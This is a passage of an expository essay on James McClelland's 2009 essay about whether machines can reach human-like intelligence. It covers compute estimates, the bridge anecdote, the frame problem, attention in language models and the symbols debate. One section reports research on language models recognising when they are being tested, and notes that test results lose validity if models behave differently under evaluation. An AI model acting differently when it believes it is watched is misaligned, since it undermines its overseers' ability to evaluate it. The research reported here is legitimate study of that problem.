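# James McClelland's 2009 essay on whether machines can reach human-like intelligence

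## The 2009 essay, its question and its answer

*Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?* is a five-page essay by the American cognitive scientist James L. (Jay) McClelland, published in February 2009 in the first volume of the journal *Cognitive Computation*. McClelland discusses the gap between what people can do with their minds and what computers could do at the time. He argues that faster computers alone will not close it, and names four other kinds of progress that he thinks are necessary.

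McClelland is a psychologist who has spent about fifty years building computer models of perception, memory and language. He taught at San Diego and Carnegie Mellon before moving to Stanford in 2006, and he is also a consulting research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *From Brain to Machine* (2024), a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he recalls, "I was never thinking about building an AI". Even so, the models he built with David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton are ancestors of today's AI systems.

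Those models are neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units loosely patterned on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, some of which raise its activity while others lower it, and sends out its own signal once its activity is high enough. The network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, and it learns through small changes to those strengths. In *The Emergent Mind*, a 2025 podcast episode from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, McClelland describes a network that learns to classify photographs. It receives each picture's pixel values and the right label ("cat", "dachshund"), but no rule for telling the animals apart.

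In the older, symbolic approach, which dominated when McClelland began, a system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as logic and ordinary programs do. Macsyma, a program of the early 1970s, used this approach to solve equations better than most people can. A neural network is usually sub-symbolic, meaning that it works through graded activations and connection strengths, none of which stands for a rule or a word. McClelland and Rumelhart's first model used single units to represent whole letters and words, until Hinton suggested spreading each letter or word over many units.

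If no unit stands for a word, McClelland attributes the ability to read one to emergence, in which a whole has abilities that none of its parts has. An ant colony behaves intelligently although single ants do not, and he thinks the same is true of brains and nerve cells. In 1986 he, Rumelhart and their research group set out this approach in two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), which gave the approach its name. It models thought as activity spread over many simple units working at once.

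### The question from 1986

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the first chapter of the 1986 work, by asking "What makes people smarter than machines?" (McClelland quoted this in 2009 as "Why are people smarter than machines?" and has used that wording since.) Machines were already quicker and more precise, but people were far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language, recalling the right memory and making plans.

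The three authors grant that better software would help, but they do not think it would be enough. Their answer is the brain's architecture. Everyday tasks require people to weigh many pieces of evidence at once, each of which is vague but could be decisive. A machine that takes one step at a time needs more time for each added piece, whereas people get faster when they have more evidence. In one of their examples, readers see a mark halfway between an H and an A as an H in THE and as an A in CAT, because the neighbouring letters help to identify it.

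In 2009, McClelland asks again whether people are still smarter than machines and, if so, why. He begins with how much the hardware has improved. By then, a desktop computer was several million times faster than the IBM 704 of 1954, had about 100,000 times the memory, and cost a thousandth as much.

McClelland also grants that a chess program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. But Deep Fritz had not learned the game. Very able people had spent a great deal of time and money building it, and he writes that one could easily argue that its play was "clever human programming combined with brute force and table lookup".

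McClelland seems to think better of a vision model by Serre, Oliva and Poggio, perhaps because it did learn. It first built a general "dictionary" of visual features from unlabeled images. The researchers then trained it to use those features to sort pictures by whether they contained an animal, and it did as well as people who saw each picture only briefly before another image masked it. Such conditions suit a network in which signals run straight from input to output, since they leave a viewer's brain little time to process the picture further. McClelland notes that the training was tailored to this one task but still calls the result impressive. It seems to him that work on language, memory retrieval and planning was advancing in a similar way, "at least up to a point".

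### The argument

McClelland does not number his steps, but the argument has roughly this shape:

1. Machines remain narrow, and they lean heavily on the people who program them.
2. More computing power might help, but it will not be sufficient by itself.
3. Progress is also necessary in computational theory, in algorithm and representation, in architecture, and in understanding what he calls "nurturance, culture, and education".
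4. Progress in the first three of these areas is very likely.

McClelland's main evidence for the first premise is a story about a bridge player who takes a hint from something outside the game, which he thinks few programs could do. He adds that the real intelligent agent in most AI is still the human programmer, though he doesn't wish to press the point.

The list in the third premise builds on the work of David Marr, a vision scientist who separated three questions about any computing system: what problem it solves, what procedure and representation it uses, and what physical form it takes. For a pocket calculator, the answers would be arithmetic, a method of adding and carrying digits in some notation, and a set of circuits. McClelland keeps the first two and adds a fourth item of his own. He adapts the third, physical form, into "architecture", which covers the overall organisation of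 a mind or program as well as the hardware.

McClelland illustrates computational theory with the problem of deciding whether two line segments that stick out from either side of an object are parts of one edge hidden behind it. Theorists had answered with hunches that they could turn into equations, such as a preference for the least curved path. Geisler and Perry instead used photographs of natural scenes to work out how often such segments belonged together. None of the existing models exactly fitted the pattern they found, but when they tested people, the judgments followed the statistics of the scenes. The models were wrong about what the problem is, a question that comes before how the brain solves it.

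A larger dispute at this level concerns what a learner should try to do. Some cognitive scientists held that it should look for an explicit structure in its data, first choosing a type of structure and then the best example of that type. Others, including McClelland, preferred to train the learner to predict well and let its internal model stay "inchoate", as it does in a neural network. In 2009 he thought that the first approach might constrain learning too much and the second too little. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, have since taken the second approach much further.

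The choice also affects which algorithms are used. Searching for explicit structure leads to methods that randomly sample many candidate structures, while prediction leads to methods that make small changes to connection strengths to reduce error. McClelland also hoped that research on the brain would offer guidance on algorithms. Researchers had shown that the codes used in early vision and hearing look like natural ways to represent the structure of real-world images and sounds, and had begun to extend this work to deeper levels.

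Under architecture, he discusses systems such as ACT-R and SOAR, which are general frameworks for modelling or building a whole mind, and the fashion for hybrids with both symbolic and sub-symbolic parts. He expected an architecture that is sub-symbolic throughout. On hardware, he thought "truly parallel computing" might take off over the next decade, and he pointed to chips that imitate nerve cells. Parallel computing did take off, but mostly on graphics processors, and brain-like chips are still not widely used.

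The last requirement arises because families, schools and other institutions structure the experience that shapes a human mind. A machine may also need to be able to use such influences.

McClelland does not define human-like intelligence in the essay. He lists the qualities he has in mind (fluidity, adaptability, creativity, purposefulness, insightfulness) but proposes no way to measure them. McClelland (2010) comes closer to a definition by locating "the real stuff" of intelligence in everyday perception, comprehension, inference and behaviour, together with the work of people like Newton and Shakespeare. This is very broad, which makes the first premise hard to test, because a critic can always point to a listed quality that a machine lacks and an enthusiast to one that it has.

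McClelland gives a conditional answer to the question in his title. A human-like machine looks achievable if the four kinds of progress arrive. He writes that computers are tools in human hands "for now", and nothing in the essay implies that they must remain so. The conditions are weaker than they first appear, because he calls the first three essential for progress in *understanding* cognitive computation and says only that success in building a human-like machine "may rely" on the fourth. The essay does not separate understanding a mind from building one, though engineers might manage the second without much of the first.

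In 1986, McClelland's main explanation for why people are smarter than machines was architecture. The 2009 essay treats architecture as one of four factors, which also include the experience and teaching a machine receives.

### The estimate of computing power

The second premise has an obvious rival, the view that machines simply lack speed, and McClelland works out the sums for it. The human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one cell affects another. Each synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and it can do so about 1,000 times a second:

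10¹⁵ synapses × 10³ operations per second = 10¹⁸ operations per second

In June 2007, IBM and Sun both announced machines that reached a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Such a machine would still be a thousand times too slow, taking 10,000 minutes, or just under a week, to do ten minutes of human thought. A thousandfold speedup takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or twenty years at one doubling every two years, so McClelland expected computers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second, an exaflop, before 2030.

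He distrusted the vendors' numbers and called them "machoflops", but a measured figure existed by the time the essay appeared. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), an edition of the standard supercomputer ranking, lists IBM's Roadrunner at 1.026 petaflops, the first machine to pass one petaflop. The first measured exaflop machine was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.102 exaflops in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). The ten doublings therefore took fourteen years, or about seventeen months each, well within the forecast time. By November 2026 there were five exaflop machines. The fastest is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

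The clusters that train and run AI models far exceed McClelland's 10¹⁸ operations a second, although the comparison is rough. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. For its count of the largest sites, Epoch AI takes that speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, so about 500 chips would in theory reach McClelland's figure. The largest AI data centre of September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or about 200 times his figure. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026 is 1.4 million, or nearly 2,800 times his figure.

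These figures are peak speeds for low-precision arithmetic, whereas TOP500 measures the speed machines reach on a demanding high-precision calculation, so "machoflops" fairly describes these figures too. But even at a tenth of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would exceed the estimate for one brain by a factor of 280.

McClelland concedes in a footnote that his estimate has errors in both directions. It is too high because only some synapses are active in any given millisecond. It is too low because it leaves out how a cell combines its inputs, how synapses change, the signals that modulate them and the processes that keep cells stable. He keeps 10¹⁸ as "a useful approximation", but it could well be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the footnote doesn't establish in which direction. The estimate also ignores the time a computer spends moving data between memory and processor. It is a rate for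 running a brain whose connections already have their strengths, so it doesn't cover the years of learning that set them.

McClelland dismisses the case for speed in one sentence, saying it "seems pretty clear" that power alone will not be enough. He gives no argument for this, but events have mostly supported him. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second without becoming human-like, and people still have to supply a learning procedure and something to learn from.

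"Might be helpful" was an understatement, however, as McClelland's own later account shows. Backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986, sends a network's error backward through its layers so that every connection can adjust. McClelland told Stanford HAI that it is the basis of virtually all of today's AI systems. But it showed what it could do in image recognition only about twenty-five years later, once Hinton and his students had a huge collection of labelled images and computers many orders of magnitude more powerful than Rumelhart's.

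### The same question since 2009

McClelland has gone on asking whether people are still smarter, or something close to it:

- 20 October 2020: University of Toronto's *N. Graham Lecture in Science* (2020), an online event with an introduction by Hinton, had the title "Are people still smarter than machines?"
- 22 October 2021: in Paris, McClelland (2021), in *Why are humans still smarter than machines?*, granted that neural networks dominated people at chess and Go, and held that they had not yet captured important aspects of human intelligence.
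- 14 September 2023: in Cambridge, McClelland (2023), in *Capturing Intelligence at the Level of Thought*, suggested that neural networks do not have thoughts in the sense that people do.
- 21 October 2025: online, McClelland (2025), in *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, accepted that some systems had exceeded human capabilities and saw good reasons to think that people "still have many advantages".

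The same autumn, he and Gaurav Suri published the book *The Emergent Mind*. In *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, an interviewer asked him whether AI was approaching the human level. He replied, "In our view, we are still smarter than our machines in many ways."

McClelland's reasons had shifted by then. When the host of the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast asked for one or two lessons that AI could still take from the brain, he named two and did not mention the programmer. The first was that a language model trains on about 100,000 times more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. The second was that signals in today's networks run from input to output, while in the brain they also run back.

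## Can a machine draw on any relevant information? The bridge example

McClelland's main evidence that machines are narrow is a story from a bridge club. In bridge, the side that wins the bidding promises to win a certain number of the thirteen rounds, called tricks. On the last deal, an expert whom McClelland calls Dave has bid six Hearts, which commits him and his partner to twelve tricks. Al, an expert who has just finished at another table, comes over, looks at all four players' cards and stays to watch.

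Dave's partner lays his cards face up, as the rules require, and the contract looks easy. But after a trick or two Al is still there. Dave reasons that Al, who has seen every hand, would have lost interest by now if the contract were as easy as it looks. He can think of only one thing that could go wrong, which would ordinarily seem unlikely, so he guards against it and makes his contract. His opponents complain to the club's director, who can do nothing because Al never said or did anything.

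McClelland's bridge program was "pretty good", but in Dave's seat it would have failed because it had no information about Al and could not have used that information anyway. He thought that even the best general architectures of the time, such as ACT-R and SOAR, could not exploit such a situation. He argued that people can because any source of information can play a part in their decisions.

A programmer might try to fix this with a rule to always consider whether anything about the situation hints at an unexpected complication. McClelland thinks a program that could apply such a rule would be an exciting advance. But because the rule excludes nothing, the program would have to search constantly through every possible inference from every aspect of the situation. He doubts that the human mind works that way.

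### How much the hint is worth

The inference itself takes very little computing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the cards split badly in 5% of hands like Dave's, and that a spectator like Al lingers 80% of the time when the hand is hard and 20% of the time when it is easy. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a bad split once Al has lingered:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

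Whether 17% is enough to change Dave's plan depends on what he would give up by changing it. If he can guard against the bad split without giving up much, he should. In a later version of the story, however, McClelland has the player choose a plan that "would ordinarily fail". If that plan works only when the cards split badly, it is the better bet only when the chance of a bad split is above 50%. For Al's hesitation to raise that chance from 5% to above 50%, he would have to be more than 19 times as likely to linger over a hard hand as over an easy one.

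A pocket calculator could do these sums once somebody had entered the figures for Al. The difficulty is in recognising that Al should be included, rather than the weather or the colour of the carpet, and the sums give a program no way to work this out.

### Fodor and the frame problem

McClelland was not sure where he had heard the story. In a footnote he suggests it was in a seminar that the philosopher Jerry Fodor taught at MIT in the autumn of 1982, and he later wrote that he did not know whether the story was true. It is weak evidence about people because it is a second-hand anecdote about an expert. At most, it illustrates what people can sometimes do.

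Fodor made the general point in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, he held that anything could be relevant when people decide what to believe, just as anything could be relevant to a scientific theory. He called the mind's central processes "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that they can draw on information from any source, and he saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining them as computation.

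McClelland agrees with Fodor that there is no limit on what people can take into account, but he draws a milder conclusion. He wrote in 2009 that the computational approaches he knew fell short, and he expected progress. Fodor also had a different kind of machine in mind, one that manipulates sentence-like symbols, and a barrier to that kind of computation would not necessarily stop a neural network.

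Fodor supported his view with the frame problem, which began in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic-based AI. Suppose a program has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. Researchers have more or less solved this by having programs assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise.

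The philosophers' version is harder. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea must then update its beliefs. The cup has moved, the teapot has not, and a spoon has moved if it was in the cup. A robot with anything like human knowledge cannot recheck every belief each time it moves an arm. It should check only the relevant ones, but which ones are relevant depends on the context. If the robot were cleaning the cupboard, the important result would be the bare patch of shelf where the cup had been. A rule for recognising the context would need another rule for which features to look at, which would need another, without end. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

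Fast lookup does not solve the problem of recognizing which information is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to supply the two words. A bridge program could likewise look up all its stored information about spectators, if something first prompted it to.

Some philosophers and AI researchers reply that people overlook things too, so a machine needs only a rough cut-off for what to consider. Fodor answered that someone still has to explain where the cut-off falls. His objection is strong if a programmer has to write the cut-off down, but weaker if the system learns from experience what usually matters.

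### Mutual constraint satisfaction

McClelland's alternative is such a system. In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, a book chapter from about 2021, he describes mutual constraint satisfaction, in which a mind settles on an interpretation whose parts all influence one another. His first example is a well-known photograph that at first looks like scattered ink blotches. No single blotch indicates a dog, but most people eventually see a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. They then see some blotches as spots on its coat and others as fallen leaves, and they even see the line of its back where the picture has no line.

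Memory can also constrain what readers expect. In another of McClelland's examples, John puts some beer in a cooler and goes to play volleyball, and someone takes the beer out. After several sentences about the match, John opens the cooler and discovers that the beer is ___. Readers expect "gone", but they would expect "warm" if someone had taken the *ice* out.

In a network like this, all the active units influence the units they connect to at the same time, and the network settles into a state that fits the evidence as a whole. No separate step lists the facts and tests each for relevance. Facts with no strong connection to the matter have little effect. Experience sets the connections, and so it also sets the boundary between relevant and irrelevant facts, which Fodor wanted explained.

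This is a good account of how clues combine, but it explains less about how Dave came to treat Al as a clue. The blotches are all in the photograph and the missing beer is in the story, but Al is not part of the game. McClelland concedes the point when he retells the bridge story in the same chapter, with Dave renamed Jeff. He writes that bringing in completely open-ended considerations "remains an important future challenge" for AI.

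### Attention in language models

By then language models had made a large advance in using context. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, a paper that also appeared in the journal *PNAS*, credit it to "query-based attention". Their example is the word "bat" in "John hit the ball with the bat", which could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and for "bat" it also produces a query, another list that serves to pick out helpful words. In a simple version, the calculation has three steps:

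sⱼ = q · rⱼ

wⱼ = e^(g sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(g sₖ)

a = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ

The first line scores how well the query q matches rⱼ, the representation of context word j. The second turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the scale factor g controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The third adds up the representations, each multiplied by its weight. The result, a, shapes the network's interpretation of "bat".

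To take invented scores, suppose "hit" scores 3, "with" scores 1, the other four context words each score 0, and g is 1. "Hit" then receives about 75% of the weight, "with" about 10%, and each of the others less than 4%, so the network favours the baseball bat.

This is relevant to the problem of the endless search. No word's weight is exactly zero, so the network uses everything in its context, and it learns from experience which matches deserve a high weight. The limited context also limits the amount of computation. Comparing every word in a 10,000-word text with every word in it takes 100 million comparisons, which is well within a computer's capacity.

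McClelland and colleagues found two gaps in the language models of 2020. First, most dealt only with language, whereas people use language to understand situations. If John spreads jam on bread with a knife dipped in poison, readers infer that the bread is dangerous, and viewers of a silent film would infer the same. Many models now take in images and sound as well as text, which narrows this gap.

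The second gap was memory. A model could use only what was in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could use a new word sensibly after seeing it once, but lost the word as soon as the context was cleared. The paper compares this to damage to the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus and quickly stores new experiences. It proposes giving models a similar store that the model's attention mechanism could search.

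### Facts that a model has learned but cannot use

A larger context window postpones the memory problem, since a model must still rely on its connection strengths for everything outside the window. Knowledge stored in connection strengths can be surprisingly inflexible. In *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, his slides for a talk at the US National Academies, McClelland uses an example from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3 further training on facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. They then questioned the model in both directions.

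| Order in training | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the exact-match scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are stronger evidence, because when the question gave the description, the model rated the right name no more likely than a random one. Yet models easily reversed a fact that was in their context.

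These results are from 2023, and the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. But somebody had to foresee that reversals would matter and change the training accordingly, which Dave's situation does not allow.

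McClelland took the success within context as "an exciting clue". He suggests that people rely on the fast system in the medial temporal lobe to store a new fact, rather than storing it directly in the slow-learning outer part of the brain. He and four colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this idea in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from old experiments with rats. In these, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze but learned where both were, though this was of no use to them at the time. When they later needed food or water, they ran straight to the right place.

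In one of the paper's four sets of tests, a network learned thousands of codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with their coded forms. It saw the full definitions, but for some codebooks the encoding exercises left out certain pairs. When it had to encode messages that used only those pairs, it scored close to zero. It could recite the definition, and it could encode the messages with the definition in its context, but it could not combine the two abilities.

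The researchers then placed a relevant document from training in the network's context, along with some irrelevant ones. Networks then did very well on the codebooks and on a test of reversed facts. The documents helped less in a maze with 20 objects, 5 of which had never been targets in training. They clearly improved the search for those 5, but performance remained far worse than for familiar targets. The networks also needed practice at using information within a single document. Without that practice, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even with the right document in context.

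Lampinen and colleagues call their method "oracle retrieval" because the experimenters, who knew the answer, made sure a relevant document was available. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the problem of finding the right memory. Their result supports McClelland's view that a separate memory would help, but it doesn't address the search-engine problem of finding relevant information when nobody has supplied the search terms.

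### Signals that run both ways

On the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast, McClelland connects the coherence of thought with his complaint that signals in today's networks travel only one way. He says a sentence that makes sense "hangs" before the mind because its parts support one another and the listener's knowledge supports them all, while a sentence in an unknown language leaves almost no trace. He thinks human thoughts are somewhat more structured in this way than a language model's, though "it's only a matter of degree".

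The complaint fits poorly with the 2020 paper, in which McClelland and his co-authors wrote that BERT, a Google language model, does use mutual constraint satisfaction. BERT processes a passage in stages, and each word's representation at one stage can affect every other word's at the next. The parts of the passage therefore influence one another, although signals only run forward, so a later stage cannot change an earlier one.

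Models that predict text one word at a time, as GPT-3 does, are more restricted, because they can interpret each word using only the words before it. The 2020 paper reproduces a scrawl of Rumelhart's that people read as "went" in "Jock and Jill went up the hill" and as "event" in a sentence about the pole vault. A model that reads strictly from left to right would have to represent the scrawl before reaching "up the hill", although it could still use the scrawl when processing the later words. It is unclear how much this restriction matters. McClelland says that neuroscientists still debate what the brain's backward connections do.

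### Models that notice the spectator

Language models now do something much like what Dave did, and the best evidence comes from tests of them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions in its background section that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information retrieval task. A later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. The relevant information, like Al's presence, was not part of the task and concerned the people around it.

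Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise a test, and they have built a benchmark to measure how reliably models do so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one such model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better.

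Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the 2026 study of six models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, it ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the classifier might be detecting differences in wording, rather than any inference by the model about who is watching. Models' unprompted remarks are closer to Dave's reasoning.

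The same sensitivity can also be a fault. A model should usually give the same answer whether the question comes from an examiner or a customer, and Li and colleagues warn that test results lose their validity if models behave differently when tested. Judging relevance includes ignoring clues that should not affect the answer, and this applies to more clues as a model becomes more sensitive.

McClelland's claim that few programs can bring in information from outside a domain is therefore out of date, at least for information that is already in a model's context. His worry about an endless search is also out of date, because attention can weigh a whole context with a limited amount of computation. This also counts against Fodor, since attention is a computation that can use everything in the context. But anyone who types out Dave's hand for a language model and mentions Al has already noticed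 most of what matters. It is much harder for a machine to pick Al out of everything in a crowded room, or to recall unprompted the one past experience that explains why he is still standing there.

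## Rule-like thought from networks that contain no rules

Training sets the weights that determine which words a language model attends to, so nobody writes rules for this. In 2009 McClelland hoped a whole mind could work this way. He envisioned an architecture that is "fundamentally sub-symbolic throughout", in which processes that researchers call symbolic, such as following a rule of grammar or logic, emerge from underlying graded computations.

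The English past tense is an example. On the symbolic account, speakers apply a rule that turns "bake" into "baked" and keep a separate list of exceptions such as "took". McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, favour networks that handle both kinds of verb with the same connections. These networks produce "baked" as if they had a rule, although no single connection contains one.

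### Structure or prediction

The 2009 essay contrasts this approach with the work of Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose learner looks for the best explicit structure in its data. Both are among the authors of the main defence of that approach, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*. Given the features of various animals, such a learner might consider arranging them in a tree, a ring, a set of clusters or a two-dimensional map. It compares these hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

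p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σₖ p(d | k) p(k)

Here h is one hypothesis, d is the data, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. As an invented example, suppose the learner considers only one tree and one ring, and at first thinks the ring is twice as likely. If the animals' features are six times as probable under the tree as under the ring, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the tree, a probability of 75%.

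Real problems have too many candidate structures to score them all, so researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random search. The program makes a small random change to its current structure. It keeps the change if the new structure is more probable, and sometimes if it is less probable, so it spends most of its time on the more probable structures.

A neural network has no list of structures to search. It makes a prediction, measures the error E, and adjusts each connection strength w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

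new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

The slope ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size. If the network learns to treat animals as if they formed a family tree, the tree exists only in the pattern of the network's connection strengths. McClelland called this kind of model "inchoate".

Both approaches use probability. Griffiths and colleagues point out that training a network is a kind of Bayesian inference, in which each possible set of connection strengths is a hypothesis. Their proponents disagree about how much structure a learner should have from the start.

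McClelland starts with little structure because, he argues, any list of structures fits nature only approximately. In speech, for example, McClelland and colleagues note that there is almost no "t" in "softly" but more of one in "swiftly", and that "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. A model that has to count whole sounds and syllables therefore begins with the wrong units.

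But McClelland also thought prediction might constrain learning too little. Theorists could offer guidance on "relatively flat" solutions, but had hardly begun to explain how a learner finds good representations with many levels. Engineers have since trained networks with many layers very successfully, largely without the theory he asked for.

Geisler and Perry used photographs to measure the probability of a hidden edge given its surroundings. Language models estimate the same sort of probability for the next word, given the text before it. Their success shows that text contains a great deal of usable information, but not what that information is, because it is spread over billions of connection strengths. Griffiths and colleagues warned in 2010 that researchers might find that a complex network solves a problem, yet not learn how or why it does.

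McClelland expected hardware to move in the same direction as the algorithms. The architectures he discussed all ran on conventional computers, which keep memory and processor apart. But he had recently joined discussions of four plans to radically reorganise computer hardware, and Carver Mead had pioneered brain-like chips more than twenty years earlier. Instead, graphics processors came into use. They calculate many connections at once but do not otherwise resemble nerve cells, so the success of neural networks did not depend on brain-like hardware.

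### The exchange of 2010

The two 2010 articles appeared side by side in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Griffiths and colleagues argued that people use different structures for different subjects. In one experiment, participants learned that horses, cows and dolphins share some property and judged whether all mammals have it. A model that arranged the animals in a tree predicted their answers better than one that placed them on a two-dimensional map. The map model did better in another experiment, in which participants learned that a type of Native American artefact is found near Houston, Durham and Orlando and judged whether it is likely to be found near all major American cities.

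These results show which structure describes people's answers, but a network might acquire either structure implicitly. McClelland and colleagues offered a case in which an explicit hypothesis seems to be the wrong explanation. Babies of eight to ten months watch an experimenter hide a toy under one lid several times and retrieve it each time. When the experimenter hides it under a second lid and makes them wait a few seconds, they reach for the first lid again. The traditional explanation is that the babies lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of their own actions.

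McClelland and colleagues prefer a model in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the new hiding place. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes reach back to the first lid even when no toy was hidden. Experimenters can also make the error appear or disappear by changing the delay or the number of earlier reaches, which is hard to explain if babies simply lack a belief about objects.

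Griffiths and colleagues replied that they were describing the problem a mind solves, and that the brain need not contain explicit trees or apply Bayes' rule. They thought it riskier to commit to a particular mechanism, since most neural networks vastly simplify real nerve cells.

They also wrote that a neural network "cannot easily reconfigure itself through linguistic input", whereas a child who thinks dolphins are fish can correct many beliefs after an adult explains that they are mammals. The claim about networks is no longer true of information in a model's context, since a user can change a language model's answers with one sentence. It is still partly true of knowledge in the connection strengths, as the failures to reverse newly trained facts showed.

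### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised a more basic objection in 1988. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain it with the example that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules. A neural network might learn one and not the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not good models of the mind.

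Some critics replied that specialised networks could be more systematic than this, and others that people are less systematic. McClelland sided with the second group in 2021, arguing that people learn to think systematically, and that only those with advanced education or similar experience can do so in a general and abstract way.

McClelland gave a similar answer to Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues, whose 2017 article *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* had become a leading argument for built-in structure. He agreed that machines still had a long way to go, but he looked for the explanation in culture and experience rather than in what he called "special purpose start-up software".

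Lake and Griffiths had both argued for explicit structure, but in a 2025 article with three colleagues they concede that neural networks show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols in the head. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

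Even newer kinds of network can learn from perfectly systematic data and still fail to generalise systematically, so a better architecture was not enough by itself. Scale and meta-learning both helped. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning new ones. The results are still uneven, and a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise not give.

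Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols for answering Marr's question of what problem a mind solves. They also observe that the successful networks all learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as language, computer code and mathematics. Their position agrees with much of McClelland's view of how minds work, but it does not support his group's harsher claim in 2010 that structured descriptions are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

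Training may also lead a network to build a symbolic system of its own. Researchers have found components in language models that copy items from the input almost regardless of what the items are, which is a very symbol-like operation. Such components work together to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But they fail when the syntax changes slightly, so together they are at best an imperfect version of a rule.

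### Logic that depends on the subject

A purely symbolic system would judge an argument's logic the same way whatever the argument was about. McClelland and seven colleagues tested whether people and language models do this in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024). They wrote new problems for three tasks so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

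The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with the statement that follows logically. People and models both did well, and the content made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, is valid. For example, this argument is invalid: "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors." It is still invalid with "write essays" in place of "are professors", but people accept that version more readily because its conclusion is believable. The models had the same bias.

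The third was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. Testing it requires turning over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 3, which can't break it. The task is usually easier with a familiar rule, such as that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

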